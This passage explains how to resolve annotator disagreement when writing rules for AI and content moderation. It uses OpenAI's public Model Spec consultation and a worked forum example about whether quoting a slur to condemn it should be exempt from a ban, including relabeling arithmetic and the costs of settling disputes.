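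OpenAI's own staff made the final decisions, adopting some amendments to its Model Spec, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI added new guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI explains that participants judged single responses and so had little reason to consider wider risks, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

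That concern is reasonable, and it also shows how limited the public's authority was. OpenAI did not check the final wording with participants, so it can't be sure that the amendments express what they wanted. It also concentrated on preferences that most participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. The consultation was therefore better at finding places where the Model Spec differed from a broad consensus than at settling norms the public disagrees about.

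According to OpenAI's 2026 account of its usual process, anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Proposals can come from public complaints, policy changes, new products, and cases where reasonable interpretations of a rule lead to different behaviour. The company has added rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18, for example. It reports that staff often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

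### Settling the dispute over the quoted slur

The forum can now deal with the comment that six of its ten moderators would remove and four would keep. The record already makes it unlikely that a moderator missed a slur or voted carelessly.

The forum next needs to find the criterion that divides the moderators, so it shows them pairs of comments that differ in one respect. All of them remove a comment that aims the slur at someone. The same four moderators keep a quotation when the writer objects to the slur, but remove it when the writer repeats it approvingly. The moderators therefore disagree about whether condemning a slur excuses quoting it, and the forum can put that question to someone in those words.

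The moderators shouldn't settle the question by vote, because the ban belongs to the forum's owner. Asking the commenter what they meant wouldn't help, since nobody disputes that. The owner should hear from people the slur targets, because either mistake would harm them. Some may say that seeing the word hurts in any context, and others that removing these comments silences the people who defend them.

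The owner can't both keep the comment and remove it. Suppose they decide to exempt quotations that condemn a slur, on the grounds that people often have to repeat abuse in order to answer it. The forum can still store the ten original verdicts for anyone who wants to study how people feel about such comments. The new instruction might read:

> Remove any comment that contains a slur, unless it quotes the slur and explicitly objects to it.

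Below it, the forum adds one comment to keep, one to remove, and the owner's reason. The word "explicitly" sets the threshold, since moderators could otherwise disagree about how obvious the objection has to be.

The forum then has to relabel old comments, including those on which moderators agreed. Suppose its training data contain 300 quotations that explicitly condemn a slur, three randomly chosen moderators judged each one, and every moderator had a 60 percent chance of reading the ban broadly. About 65 of the quotations would have three votes to remove (0.6³ = 21.6 percent) and another 130 would have two, so about 195 would now have the wrong majority label. If the forum reviewed only the comments on which moderators had disagreed, it would miss the 65 with unanimous votes, a third of the mislabeled quotations.

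Finally, moderators who took no part in the discussion should apply the new instruction to comments they haven't seen. The original ten may agree because they remember the discussion, even if the text is still unclear.

### When a new rule costs too much

Settling a dispute takes time. Each of the four stages in Schaekermann's experiment took about 15 minutes, so the full procedure took a worker about an hour, although the first stage alone would have produced labels. About 22 percent of workers dropped out, and the researchers had to exclude 110 of 418 groups. Moderators also have to handle new comments while they wait for a decision. In the meantime, the forum could hide quoted slurs behind a warning, which is easier to reverse than deleting them.

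If ten moderators each spend 45 minutes discussing quotations, they use 450 minutes, which is enough time for an owner who takes three minutes per case to decide 150 cases. A forum that sees ten such comments a year would do better to send them all to the owner. This changes if a model will learn from the labels, because it may apply the wrong reading to far more comments than the moderators see.

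A new rule can also fit the old disputes too closely. After exempting quotations that object to a slur, the forum might add exceptions for lyrics, screenshots and book titles until moderators can't remember them all. Somebody will also get round the ban by posting a slur and adding that it's a terrible word. Kraus and Kroll warn that overly rigid definitions can stop annotators from using their own understanding of a concept. To guard against these problems, the forum could set aside some of the disputed comments before drafting the rule, then check whether the rule gives the verdicts the owner wants on them. If every new comment needs another exception, the owner probably hasn't yet worked out what the ban is for.
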